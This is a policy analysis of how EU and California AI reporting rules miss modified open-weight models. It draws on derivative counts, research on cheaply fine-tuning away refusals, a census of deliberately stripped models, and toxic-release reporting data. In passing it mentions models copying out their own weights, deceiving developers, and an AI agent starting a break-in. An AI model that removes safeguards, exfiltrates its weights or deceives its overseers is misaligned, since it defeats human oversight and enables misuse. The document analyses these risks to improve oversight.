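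In *More on SB 53*, Neil Chilson argued that the bill appeared to make original developers liable to fines for changes that strangers made to their models, and he proposed a sentence to rule this out. The Legislature didn't include such a sentence, but the enacted wording gives his reading little support. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, and a stranger who uploads a modified copy is not the developer deploying it. Latham & Watkins also reads SB 53, unlike SB 1047, as imposing no downstream liability on developers.

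### A small fine-tune that removes safeguards

Removing a model's refusals is the hardest case for both laws, and it also takes the least compute. A person could try it with 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each, run through the model three times. For the 300-billion-weight model, this would take about 2.7 × 10^18 operations, roughly one six-millionth of the EU's threshold.

Yet the Commission's underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes a model's systemic risk, and a model that now helps with an attack it used to refuse arguably meets that test. The one-third criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could in theory treat the person who modified the model as a provider even if the modification falls below that threshold.

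The Commission probably won't make this argument. Its FAQ says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it defines by the one-third threshold. A spokesperson told the press the same, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The Act also applies only to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who uploads a modified model could argue that it doesn't cover them. Even if the Commission won, one person with a rented computer would be responsible for assessing the risks of a systemic-risk model.

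California doesn't have an equivalent of the Commission's underlying test. Since the modifier hasn't used 10^26 operations, the effect of the change doesn't matter.

### Merged and compressed models

Two other common changes involve little or no training. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. The merged model sometimes has strengths from each. Compression, usually done by storing each weight less precisely (quantisation), lets a model run on cheaper hardware. Averaging two models of 300 billion weights takes under 10^12 operations, which an ordinary laptop can do in minutes if it can read the files quickly enough.

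The guidelines seem to cover merging. A provider calculating a model's total training compute has to include the compute behind any existing weights that it combined or started from. A merge of two unrelated models that took 6 × 10^24 operations each would then total 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the systemic-risk threshold.

But this passage is about the total compute for the finished model, while the one-third rule is about the compute "used for the modification". If the modification included the compute in existing weights, every fine-tune would exceed the threshold, because every fine-tune starts from existing weights, and the rule would have no effect. The only workable reading is that a person who merges models has used almost no compute and doesn't become a provider, even when the total for the merged model is above 10^25.

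Compression doesn't usually make a model more capable, and often makes it slightly worse, but it lets many more people run it. That matters a good deal for the risk of misuse, yet compute doesn't reflect it. Distillation, covered earlier, is missed in a similar way because the Commission tells providers not to count the compute used to train the larger model.

### A base model just under the threshold

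The same mismatch between the total and the modification creates a gap for fine-tunes of models trained with close to 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 operations. If DeepSeek itself used another 10^24 to train it further, the total would pass 10^25 and DeepSeek would have to notify the Commission.

An unrelated company that did the same training would have no reporting duties, because its duties would start at a third of the original model's training compute, about 3.2 × 10^24 operations. Any outside modification using between 3 × 10^23 and 3.2 × 10^24 operations would produce a model above the EU's threshold for which nobody has to report incidents. The Commission could designate DeepSeek's original model, but that would put the duties on DeepSeek, not on the company that took the total over the threshold.

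### Cursor's Composer 2

Until recently, it was reasonable to assume that nobody would spend more on changing an open-weight model than its developer had spent making it. The Commission wrote in 2025 that few modifications would meet its criterion and called the rule "primarily forward-looking", but by March 2026 there was a plausible example of one that did.

Cursor, a San Francisco company that sells a coding tool, released Composer 2 without mentioning that the model was built on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor confirmed that it had used Kimi K2.5 after users spotted references to Kimi. Moonshot also confirmed this in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), and said Cursor was using the model under an authorised commercial partnership.

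In a post that Dataconomy reproduces, Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, wrote that about a quarter of all the compute spent on the final model went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead gives the quarter as a share of pretraining only, which would leave out the reinforcement learning.

If he is right, Cursor used three times as much compute as the base model took, which is nine times the EU's threshold. Even if his figure were eight times too high, Cursor would still be over the threshold. So if Composer 2 is a general-purpose model on the EU market, Cursor, not Moonshot, is very probably its provider.

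Whether Composer 2 is also a systemic-risk model depends on how much compute went into training its base model, Kimi K2.5. Epoch AI estimates 5.8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Cursor's own training would then account for about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, bringing the total to about 2.3 × 10^25, more than twice the threshold.

The total may be too high. Kimi K2.5 uses about 32 billion weights per token, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, so Cursor's share would equal ordinary training on about 90 trillion tokens, which is a lot for a company of its size. Robinson may have been counting chip time, which reinforcement learning tends to use less efficiently than pretraining. But even if Cursor's true share were a quarter as large, the total would still just exceed 10^25.

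Cursor could argue that a coding model isn't general-purpose, although the Commission counts code as text and Composer 2 was built from a model that clearly was general-purpose. It could also accept that Composer 2 is general-purpose but try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by showing that it doesn't match the most advanced models. Cursor's own marketing would make that harder to argue. The Decoder reports that Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's internal coding benchmark, between Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2 and GPT-5.4 Thinking at 63.9.

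Cursor's training used about a sixth of the compute in California's reporting threshold. Its next model, Composer 2.5, came out in May 2026 on the same base, and Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share of the compute at 85%. Using Epoch's figure for the base, Cursor's share is about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, a third of the threshold. Cursor, which is based in San Francisco, may therefore have to report incidents with both models to the EU but not to California.

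### Who has to report an incident with a derivative

If the modifier of a systemic-risk model crosses the one-third threshold, it has to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The original provider may have to report them too. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that both companies may need to comply with the rules for general-purpose models.

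If the modifier hasn't crossed the one-third line, as is usual, only the original provider could have a duty to report, and only if its model is in the systemic-risk class. There is a fair argument that such a provider does have this duty. The Commission defines a serious incident as one in which a model "directly or indirectly" leads to serious harm, and harm caused by a lightly modified copy is at least indirectly connected to the original. The Commission also justifies the one-third rule by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk, which implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including attempts to remove safeguards.

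The provider could argue that a model is no longer its own once others have removed the safeguards. The guidelines don't settle this, and the AI Office has had enforcement powers only since August 2026.

The Commission considers that the reporting duty covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights or a model copying out its own weights, though the Act's text is less clear. This weakens the argument in the previous section that a non-signatory needn't report a theft that has hurt nobody, although a provider could still contest the Commission's reading in court. That reading would matter for a modifier like Cursor, which keeps its version closed, but much less for the original developer, whose weights are already public.

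In California, a frontier developer must report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". How well that covers derivatives depends on the kind of incident:

- Unauthorised modification of weights that leads to injury doesn't fit, because an open licence authorises people to modify them.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk probably does fit. The Act defines catastrophic risk to include risks from a developer's deployment of a model, and deployment includes making it available for others to modify.
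- Loss of control that causes death or injury could fit, if the derivative still counts as the developer's model.
- Deception doesn't fit if a derivative deceives the person who modified it, because the Act covers only deception against the frontier developer.

Reports of deception by a model were California's only possible source of early warning, so the state gets none about derivatives. Even the original developer has to report to California only if the original model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, and published estimates suggest that few if any open-weight models have passed that threshold.

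Even where the original provider has a duty to report, it often won't learn of the incident. *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer on an earlier draft, says in the bill's defence that developers wouldn't face penalties for failing to report incidents they couldn't have known about, such as misuse of an open-source model. This is fair to developers, but it means that an honest, fully compliant developer may report nothing.

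People who know part of what happened usually have no duty to report it. A hospital whose network has been attacked may know the damage but not which model was involved. The company hosting the derivative may know which weights its customer was running but not what the customer did with the output. The modifier may recognise its own work in a news report but has no more duty to say so than a bystander does. If users hadn't noticed the references to Kimi in Composer 2, even someone investigating that model might not have connected it to Moonshot.

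The code requires its signatories to search the press and incident databases, which would catch some well-publicised cases, but most developers of leading open-weight models haven't signed it. A modifier or a victim could also report an incident through California's public portal.

### Arguments for and against a high line

The Commission defends the one-third rule mainly as a way to spare businesses that adapt existing models. Its FAQ says that the "vast majority" of developers should be able to build on a model without excessive burden, and most European companies that use AI do build on existing models. A shop that fine-tunes a model to answer questions about returns shouldn't need a copyright policy. The rule is also fairly easy to apply, because a developer can usually estimate the compute its changes will need before it starts.

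A lower threshold might not give the AI Office much more useful information, either. The office would have to read reports from thousands of developers who had made harmless changes, such as adapting a model for customer service, while anyone who removed a model's safeguards in order to misuse it would be unlikely to report the change.

But compute doesn't measure the change in risk. The Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. It defends the one-third threshold by saying that a model modified with that much compute can be expected to change significantly. That is a good reason to cover modifiers above the threshold, but it doesn't show that modifications below it change little. Teaching a model to stop refusing requests, for example, may take very little text compared with teaching it a new language.

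Using a ratio makes this worse for the largest models, because the more compute the original took to train, the more compute an outside developer can use to change it without reporting. Someone who uses 1.6 × 10^25 operations to modify the 5 × 10^25 model stays below the threshold, although a company that trained a new model with the same compute would be presumed to have created a systemic risk.

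The line doesn't depend on the size of the business either. A multinational bank and a two-person start-up that each fine-tune a model with 10^22 operations both have no duties, while a small company that retrains a model heavily does. If the aim is to protect small firms, an exemption based on size would do it more directly, though it would have the same weaknesses as California's revenue threshold.

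The burden argument is strongest for documentation, which every covered modifier would have to write even if nothing went wrong. It is much weaker for incident reports, because a modifier whose model never harms anyone would never have to file one. A duty to report serious incidents would therefore add almost no work for the returns bot's owner. Under the Commission's rule, however, modifiers who are exempt from documentation are also exempt from reporting that their model has hurt somebody.

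## How many modified open-weight models exist and what harm is traced to them

Almost nobody who modifies an open-weight model has to report to the EU or California. How much this matters depends on how many modified models there are and how much harm people do with them. Hundreds of thousands of modified models certainly exist, and people have deliberately removed the safeguards from thousands of them. The evidence of severe harm is clearest for AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and weak for the weapons and cyberattacks that California counts as catastrophic risks.

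### Counting derivatives

Nearly all the counts come from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. It held 2.96 million public models by August 2026, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) reports 100,576 new models for 2022 and 1,145,805 for 2025.

People who upload a model to Hugging Face can tag it with its parent and say whether it is a fine-tune, a merge, a quantised copy or an adapter, which is a small file of extra weights that works on top of the original. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these tags to draw family trees for the 1.86 million models then on the site. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants. Only 18 came directly from IBM's model, and 13 of those were quantised copies. The other 128 all descended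 from two of the five direct fine-tunes, so IBM would have missed them if it had tracked only the first generation.

The tags are voluntary, and *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 568,496 of 1,922,385 models (29.6%) had a tag naming a parent model. The rest include original models, test uploads and derivatives whose makers didn't acknowledge the parent, and nobody knows how many there are of each. Cursor didn't mention Kimi K2.5 when it released Composer 2, and a hobbyist, with less reputation to protect, has less reason to credit a parent model.

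Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, has the most derivatives, but counts of them vary a lot. Hugging Face (2026) published two figures in March, and Constellation Research quotes another from Hugging Face's August report. Alibaba gave its own total in a statement to Fortune (2026). *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) instead measured Qwen's share of new derivatives, starting from a list of about 1,500 leading open models.

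| Count | What it includes | Result for Qwen | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, March 2026 | Derivatives of Qwen models | Over 113,000 | Depends on uploaders naming the parent |
| Hugging Face, March 2026 | Every model that carries a Qwen tag | Over 200,000 | May include models only loosely related to Qwen |
| Hugging Face, August 2026, in Constellation Research | "Qwen-based models" | 151,448 | Covers one site only |
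| Alibaba, August 2026, in Fortune | The company's own total | Over 300,000 | Twice Hugging Face's figure, from an interested party |
| Lambert and Brand, February 2026 | New derivatives of listed models with more than five downloads, without copies converted for home use | 69% of that month's new derivatives | Probably misses derivatives of derivatives |

According to the August report, Google's models have 82,506 derivatives, and Qwen has 2.6 times as many as Meta, which puts Meta at about 58,000. The report also estimates that people added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in 2026. The March and August totals imply about 250 a day, so Hugging Face probably counted slightly differently each time.

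Some derivatives in these totals aren't meaningfully different models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, counts 28,531 Qwen models converted to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. Qwen's own team published 54 of them. The converted copies do about what the originals do. Spam can also inflate the totals, and Lambert and Brand attribute a spike in June 2024 mostly to spam that got past their filter.

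The totals also omit many modified models. A bank that fine-tunes Llama for its own staff has no reason to publish the result. They don't include models on ModelScope, a Chinese alternative to Hugging Face, or versions that people share privately. The published figures overstate the number of distinct public models and don't count private ones, which quite possibly make up most of the modified models in serious commercial use.

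### Most are small and little used

According to theCUBE Research, 85.6% of models on Hugging Face, counting both originals and derivatives, have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of models account for 99.2% of all downloads. Hugging Face's March report put the share with fewer than 200 downloads at only about half. The site's growth from 2.43 million to 2.96 million models between January and August doesn't explain the gap, because a 50% share would have risen to only about 59% even if every new model had hardly any downloads. The two reports must therefore use different definitions. Both still show that downloads are very concentrated, since in the March report the top 200 models account for 49.6% of them.

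The popular models are also mostly small. Models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads among models that declare their size, and those with more than 100 billion account for about 1%. The AI Wire mentions a model that people and programs downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months. It's an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that a search engine can compare documents, and it can't write text or malware.

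This is good evidence that the typical derivative is harmless, but it doesn't show that people ignore derivatives. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads, finds that 7% of downloads went to models at least two modifications away from an original. According to Hugging Face, independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and many of these developers compress, adapt and republish other people's models.

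Downloads are a rough measure of use. Lambert and Brand point out that any request for a model's files counts as a download, so automated software tests inflate the number. A company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers with it adds only one download.

Popularity matters much less for misuse, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one copy of one capable model. A derivative with 40 downloads is as useful for this as one with 40 million. Large models can also now run outside data centres. The AI Wire reports GGUF versions of models with up to about 2.8 trillion weights, although running one that large still takes far more memory than a normal computer has.

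### Whether safeguards survive modification

Developers' main safeguard inside an open-weight model is training it to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers have repeatedly shown that this training is easy to undo. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises several experiments. In one, Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights for under $200 in computing costs. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training examples are harmless.

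The second result makes unsafe derivatives harder to count. The shop that fine-tunes a model to answer questions about returns could weaken the model's refusals without knowing it. Nobody would label that model as unsafe, so a search for models without safeguards would miss it. It probably wouldn't do much harm as long as only the shop's customers use it, and only to ask about returns.

Developers have not found a reliable way to stop people removing safeguards from open-weight models since Llama 2 was released in 2023. UK AISI describes removing them as quick and cheap. The most promising alternative is to take dangerous material out of the training text, so that a model without refusals can provide less of it. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that this prevents misuse more robustly, but calls the available techniques immature.

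A test of the original model gives a government only part of the information it needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends assessing the worst case by testing what a model can do after malicious fine-tuning. The official assessments of Chinese models' safeguards mostly cover the models as their developers released them.

CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop cyber exploits. CAISI and AISI also jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights. CAISI reports that Kimi K3 did better on a benchmark of exploit development than GLM-5.2, which had been the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June. According to the trade publication TechInformed, the two agencies found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations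 during the tests.

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, counts five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025 and calls the models' safeguards consistently weak. There is some politics in these assessments. The CNAS article argues for going on the offensive against Chinese developers, and NIST, which houses CAISI, announced the DeepSeek evaluation with a quotation from the commerce secretary about American dominance. But the British institute, which has less of a stake in the US-China rivalry, took part in the Kimi K3 tests.

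Removing a model's refusals doesn't make it more useful to a hacker if it never refused to write exploits. The leading Chinese models already help with hacking, so a government may learn very little about that risk from the number of versions with refusals removed. Removing refusals matters more when the original model's safeguards work.

### How many people have stripped on purpose

The most detailed count is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. The researchers searched for terms that people use to advertise models without safeguards, checked the pages of prolific uploaders, and used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 candidates.

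The researchers found 3,471 original models whose makers had intentionally removed the safeguards, 8,164 compressed copies that other people had made of these, and 547 merges. The total is about 12,200 models, or 0.5% of those on the site at the start of 2026. No human checked GPT-5's sorting, and the researchers didn't measure its error rate. The true number could be lower if GPT-5 wrongly included some models, but the search also missed models whose makers didn't advertise that the safeguards had been removed.

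10a Labs cites two other studies with comparable totals, 8,608 and about 11,000 models. In the study of 8,608, models whose makers had tried to remove the refusals complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so about a quarter of such requests still failed.

About 89 new originals appeared each month until late 2025, when someone released a tool that automated the work. After that, about 338 appeared each month. Copying makes the models hard to remove. One account that had published 936 compressed copies has disappeared from Hugging Face, but according to 10a Labs, copies of them survive elsewhere.

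Roughly 30% of the stripped models come from Meta's Llama and another 30% from Alibaba's Qwen, based on combining 10a Labs' percentages. Neither company has signed the EU code of practice, but the effect of this may be limited, because 41% of the stripped models have only 3 to 8 billion weights. Training an 8-billion-weight model on 20 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. So for many of these models, neither the original developer nor the person who removed the safeguards has a duty to report incidents.

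10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend a stripped model. It classed 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It called the rest ambiguous. The largest group, 37%, were general chatbots, and many others were for processing documents or for sexual role-play. The projects have about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes) in total, an average of about seven each, which suggests that most have few users.

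Businesses as well as hobbyists offer modified models. One company that sells access to mainstream models commissioned a version of a Mistral model with few refusals and sells it alongside them. Because this is commercial activity, the company couldn't argue, as a hobbyist might, that the AI Act doesn't apply to it. But an ordinary fine-tune of a 24-billion-weight model would fall far below the one-third threshold, so the company almost certainly has nothing to report.

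### What harm has been traced

None of this shows that anyone has been hurt. A project designed to write malware may never have produced any that worked, and 10a Labs didn't try to connect the projects to victims.

The firmest link between modified open-weight models and severe harm concerns images. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The modification is an important part of this harm.

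Neither reporting system is likely to record child abuse imagery made with modified models. Such imagery isn't a catastrophic risk under SB 53. In the EU, a serious infringement of fundamental rights can be a serious incident, but only providers of systemic-risk models have to report one. Image generators are less likely to be in that category because they usually take much less compute to train than the largest language models. The AI Office could therefore receive no reports about the worst documented use of modified models even if everyone involved complied with Article 55.

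For language models the evidence is much weaker. MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026) reports that in February 2026 AISI published tests of 14 language models on long tasks that imitate the steps of real crimes. The models gave little practical help with fraud, although uncensored open-weight models posed a higher risk than closed models with guardrails. That suggests removing safeguards does make crime easier, but that the models offer little help to begin with. I'd be cautious about extending this to hacking, where the best open-weight models have improved a lot since February.

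Hugging Face calls the July 2026 attack on its systems the first known long-running break-in that an AI agent began by itself, but the OpenAI models behind it weren't modified open-weight models. The AI Wire reports that Hugging Face's staff used a modified open-weight model, a quantised copy of GLM-5.2 run on their own computers, to finish analysing the attack code after the guardrails of leading closed models blocked the work.

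### Why tracing is hard

To trace a crime to a modified model, an investigator has to establish that the criminal used AI, which model they used, and whether someone had modified it. The recipient of a fraudulent email sees only the email. The police will probably learn more if they seize the sender's computer and find the model's files on it. Investigators often seize computers in abuse-image cases anyway, which may be one reason the evidence is better for those crimes.

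Finding a model's file doesn't always reveal which model it was made from. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found that 70% of models had no tag naming a parent model. Model cards, the written descriptions on Hugging Face, also contain less information the further a model is from the original. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derivatives have cards labeled as automatically generated.

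Sources disagree on what share of models have a model card. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) says that over 60% have none, and calls models of unknown origin "lost models". Laufer and colleagues found a card for 67%, though they counted cards as short as 11 characters.

Licences are unreliable evidence too. A derivative's licence differed from its parent's in about 15% of the 320,065 parent-child pairs that Laufer and colleagues compared, and the change was usually to a more permissive licence. Google's Gemma licence restricts sexually explicit uses and requires anyone who shares a derivative to pass the terms on. When a Gemma derivative's licence changes, the new one most often has no such restrictions, so someone who downloads the derivative may never learn of them.

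The studies that count derivatives examine models rather than crimes, so they don't measure how often investigators identify the model used in a crime. Without that rate, what a lack of traced cases shows depends on the type of harm. An attack that killed more than 50 people would make the news whether or not anyone identified the model, so the lack of a known catastrophe involving a derivative is fairly good evidence that there hasn't been one. The same reasoning doesn't apply to fraud or small-scale hacking, because there could be thousands of cases involving stripped models that victims would report as ordinary fraud and hacking.

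The evidence that open-weight models haven't caused catastrophes also comes mostly from a period when they were less capable. In 2024 the NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them. GLM-5.3, which can build complete exploits without human help, came out in August 2026, and we can't learn much from two months without a disaster.

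## How missing developers distort an industry-wide picture of risk

From 2027, Cal OES will publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and anyone who wants to know how dangerous the AI industry is will probably start there. The argument that this will mislead them has three premises:

1. People read official summaries as a picture of the whole industry.
2. The developers and modifiers who don't report carry some of the industry's risk.
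3. Their risk differs, in amount or in kind, from that of the developers who do report.

If all three premises hold, the picture is biased, and collecting more reports from the same companies won't correct it. Even if the last one doesn't hold, the reported total of incidents is too low whenever a missing developer has had an incident, however similar that developer is to the others.

### A formula for the error

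Suppose an industry has 20 developers. A reporting law covers eight of them, and each of those has three incidents in a year. The other 12 have one incident each and don't report it. The reports show 24 of the industry's 36 incidents. Covered developers average 3 incidents each, but the average across all 20 developers is 1.8.

The error in the average follows a simple formula, which statisticians also use for surveys that some people don't answer:

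error in the average = missing share × (covered average − missing average)

The true average is a weighted mix of the two groups, (1 − s) × C + s × M, where s is the missing share, C the covered average and M the missing average. Subtracting this from C gives the gap between the covered and true averages, s × (C − M). In the example, the gap is 12/20 × (3 − 1) = 1.2, so the true average is 3 − 1.2 = 1.8.

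The same missing companies make the total a third too low and the average two-thirds too high. If they had three incidents each, as the covered developers do, the average would be right however many of them were missing. If they had five each, the error in the average would be 12/20 × (3 − 5), or −1.2 incidents per developer, and the covered developers would look safer than the industry as a whole.

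The number of reported incidents can also rise when every developer has as many incidents as the year before, for example if two of the missing developers cross the threshold and have to start reporting.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | 8 | 10 |
| Incidents in the reports | 24 | 26 |
| Average per covered developer | 3 | 2.6 |
| All incidents | 36 | 36 |
| True average | 1.8 | 1.8 |

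Quoting the official figures correctly, one newspaper could report that incidents had risen by 8% and another that the average developer had become 13% safer.

California's first few summaries are likely to have this problem. Epoch AI projects that the number of models above 10^26 operations will grow about tenfold between mid-2025 and the start of 2027. If even a few of the new models come from companies that had no frontier model before, the number of companies required to report will grow quickly.

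The comparison between the two groups also depends on whether incidents are averaged per developer or per user. Suppose the eight covered developers have 960 million users between them and the 12 missing ones have 60 million. The covered group has one incident per 40 million users, and the missing group has one per 5 million. The covered group then has three times as many incidents per developer, but the missing group has eight times as many per user.

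### Whether people read reports this way

Cal OES hasn't published a summary yet, but supporters of this kind of law clearly want its reports to serve as evidence about AI in general. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the conclusions of the expert panel that Governor Newsom convened, recommends adverse event reporting as a way to monitor what models do after release. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as an attempt to generate evidence for later decisions, because acting early may entrench bad policies and waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks.

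Pollution reporting has a much longer record. Since the late 1980s, American industrial plants have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes them in the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI). EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), the proceedings of an EPA-sponsored workshop, describes how people use the data. EPA ranks states and industries by reported releases, and campaign groups publish lists of the worst polluters. Academics have cited a 45% fall in reported releases from 1988 to 1995 as evidence that disclosure makes companies pollute less.

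EPA warns readers about the data's limitations in its annual Toxics Release Inventory report, but it has also called the programme "tremendously successful", citing the falling totals. If a regulator that knows the limits of its data treats the totals as a measure of progress, journalists and legislators will probably do the same with a short, anonymous summary of AI incidents.

### Toxic releases in Massachusetts

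The TRI also provides the best measurement of how much a reporting threshold can distort a trend. A plant has to report on a chemical only if it manufactures or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or otherwise uses more than 10,000 pounds. A plant that cuts its use from 10,500 pounds to 9,500 disappears from the data for that chemical, even if it releases almost as much as before.

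Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that reporting thresholds could account for up to 40% of the decline in reported toxic releases in Massachusetts. She could do this because the state, unlike the federal programme, requires plants to report how much of a chemical they use and includes an optional question asking why a plant has stopped reporting on a chemical.

An earlier version of the study, which she wrote under the name Lori Snyder, is in EPA's 2004 proceedings and gives the method in detail. From 1990 to 1999, 1,092 plants filed 23,200 reports on individual chemicals. In 3,758 cases, a plant reported on a chemical one year and not the next. Plants gave a reason, which was optional, in about a third of these cases. Two-thirds of those plants' answers were that the plant still used the chemical, but in an amount below the threshold. For the cases without an answer,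 Snyder predicted the reason from the year and the plant's chemical use, releases and industry.

She then estimated the unreported releases, which most users of the data implicitly assume are zero. At the other extreme, she assumed that a plant that fell below the threshold kept releasing as much as in its last report indefinitely. Reported releases fell by 54% from 1991 to 1999. Under the extreme assumption, total releases fell by only 31%, so missing releases could explain 23 of the 54 percentage points. If the missing releases instead shrink by about 5% a year, the fall is 36%.

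The extreme assumption is more plausible than it may sound. In 287 cases, a plant stopped reporting a chemical and later resumed, and its releases were then on average 796 pounds higher than before it stopped. The estimate still depends heavily on the assumptions. When Snyder counted only plants that had said they were below the threshold, and used no predictions, the missing releases explained at most 15% of the decline. The estimate also depends on the starting year. Measured from 1990, the first year of the data, reported releases fell by 37%, but under the extreme assumption releases hardly fell at all.

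The thresholds did more damage to comparisons between plants. Snyder sorted plants into four equal groups each year, from cleanest to dirtiest, and checked how many changed group when she added the missing releases. According to the published abstract, the groupings may be wrong up to 45% of the time. That figure may be a mistake, unless she recalculated it for the 2008 article. In the 2004 version, 2,950 of the 6,590 yearly rankings for total releases stayed in the same group, which is 45%, so 55% changed.

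The errors were also more common among plants that looked clean. Among plants that the reports placed in the dirtiest group, 24% belonged in a cleaner one under the extreme assumption. Among plants in the cleanest group, 66% belonged in a dirtier one, and about one in 11 belonged in the dirtiest. AI incident reports probably have the same weakness, because a developer that reports no incidents isn't necessarily safe.

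The percentages themselves don't apply to AI. Snyder warns against applying them even to the rest of the United States, because the average plant elsewhere released about seven times as much as the average plant in Massachusetts. Her method also works only for plants that once reported and then stopped, and most of the missing AI developers have never reported to anyone.

The reporting gap is also worse for AI than for toxic chemicals, because a developer can get below a compute threshold by training more efficiently, and the resulting model may be more capable than the one it replaces. A plant gets below its threshold by using less of a toxic chemical, which is often a small improvement in itself.

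The opposite change came in 2001, when EPA cut the federal reporting threshold for lead to 100 pounds. The number of plants reporting on lead rose from 1,997 to 8,444, and reported releases rose from 374 million pounds to 443 million. About half of the increase came from plants that hadn't reported the year before, so much of the apparent jump in lead pollution was only a jump in reporting. The average per reporting plant fell from about 187,000 pounds to about 52,000. As in the invented example, wider reporting made the total look worse and the average look better.

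### Cut-off sampling and greenhouse gases

Leaving out small units can be reasonable. Statisticians do it deliberately in cut-off sampling, where they survey only units above a chosen size. If ten steel mills make 97% of a country's steel and 200 small foundries make the rest, a statistics office can survey only the mills and add 3% for the foundries, which saves work for both the office and the foundries.

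With a cut-off sample, the statistician can't use the data to calculate how far the result is likely to be from the truth. That calculation requires every unit to have some chance of selection, as in a random sample, and a cut-off sample gives the small units none. The statistician needs another source to know how much those units matter.

EPA's greenhouse gas programme does well at covering most emissions without requiring every emitter to report. It covers facilities that emit at least 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, along with companies that supply fuels and industrial gases. In the 2009 rule that set up the programme, EPA said it had looked for the categories with the most significant emissions while minimising the number of reporters, and estimated that the rule would cover about 85% of US emissions. Power Magazine reported that the National Association of Manufacturers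 wanted a threshold of 100,000 tons instead, which the association said would cut the number of companies reporting from about 13,000 to 7,000 and still capture 82%. The association had an interest in a higher threshold, but if its figures are roughly right, the 6,000 smaller companies together added only about three percentage points.

Facilities covered by the US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program emit about 3 billion tons themselves, which is only about half of the US total, according to EPA's *What is the GHGRP?* Adding the emissions that will result when people burn the suppliers' products brings the share to 85–90%. The programme therefore captures most car exhaust without requiring drivers to report, but it leaves out agriculture entirely.

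EPA can state these percentages because it has a second source, the Inventory. EPA's *GHGRP and the U.S. Inventory of Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Sinks* describes it as a yearly estimate of all national emissions, based on national figures such as fuel use. Dividing the emissions that companies report by the Inventory total gives the coverage. The two sources aren't fully independent, since EPA also uses the companies' reports to improve the Inventory.

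EPA can't state the programme's coverage where it has no good outside estimate. It has no exact figure for the share of emissions from oil and gas operations that the programme captures, according to its *What percentage of emissions from petroleum and natural gas systems are reported*. Emissions below the threshold are hard to quantify. Smaller facilities may also have different kinds of equipment from larger ones, so their emissions can't be estimated by assuming they are the same operations on a smaller scale.

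EPA proposed in September 2025 to end the programme's reporting requirements for most categories, but it hasn't made a final decision and has postponed the deadline for 2025 data to March 2027, according to National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again*.

Cut-off sampling is fairly safe when the cut-off measures the quantity of interest, or something that closely tracks it, and an outside source shows that the small units' share is small and stable. The greenhouse gas programme meets these conditions reasonably well because its threshold is a quantity of emissions.

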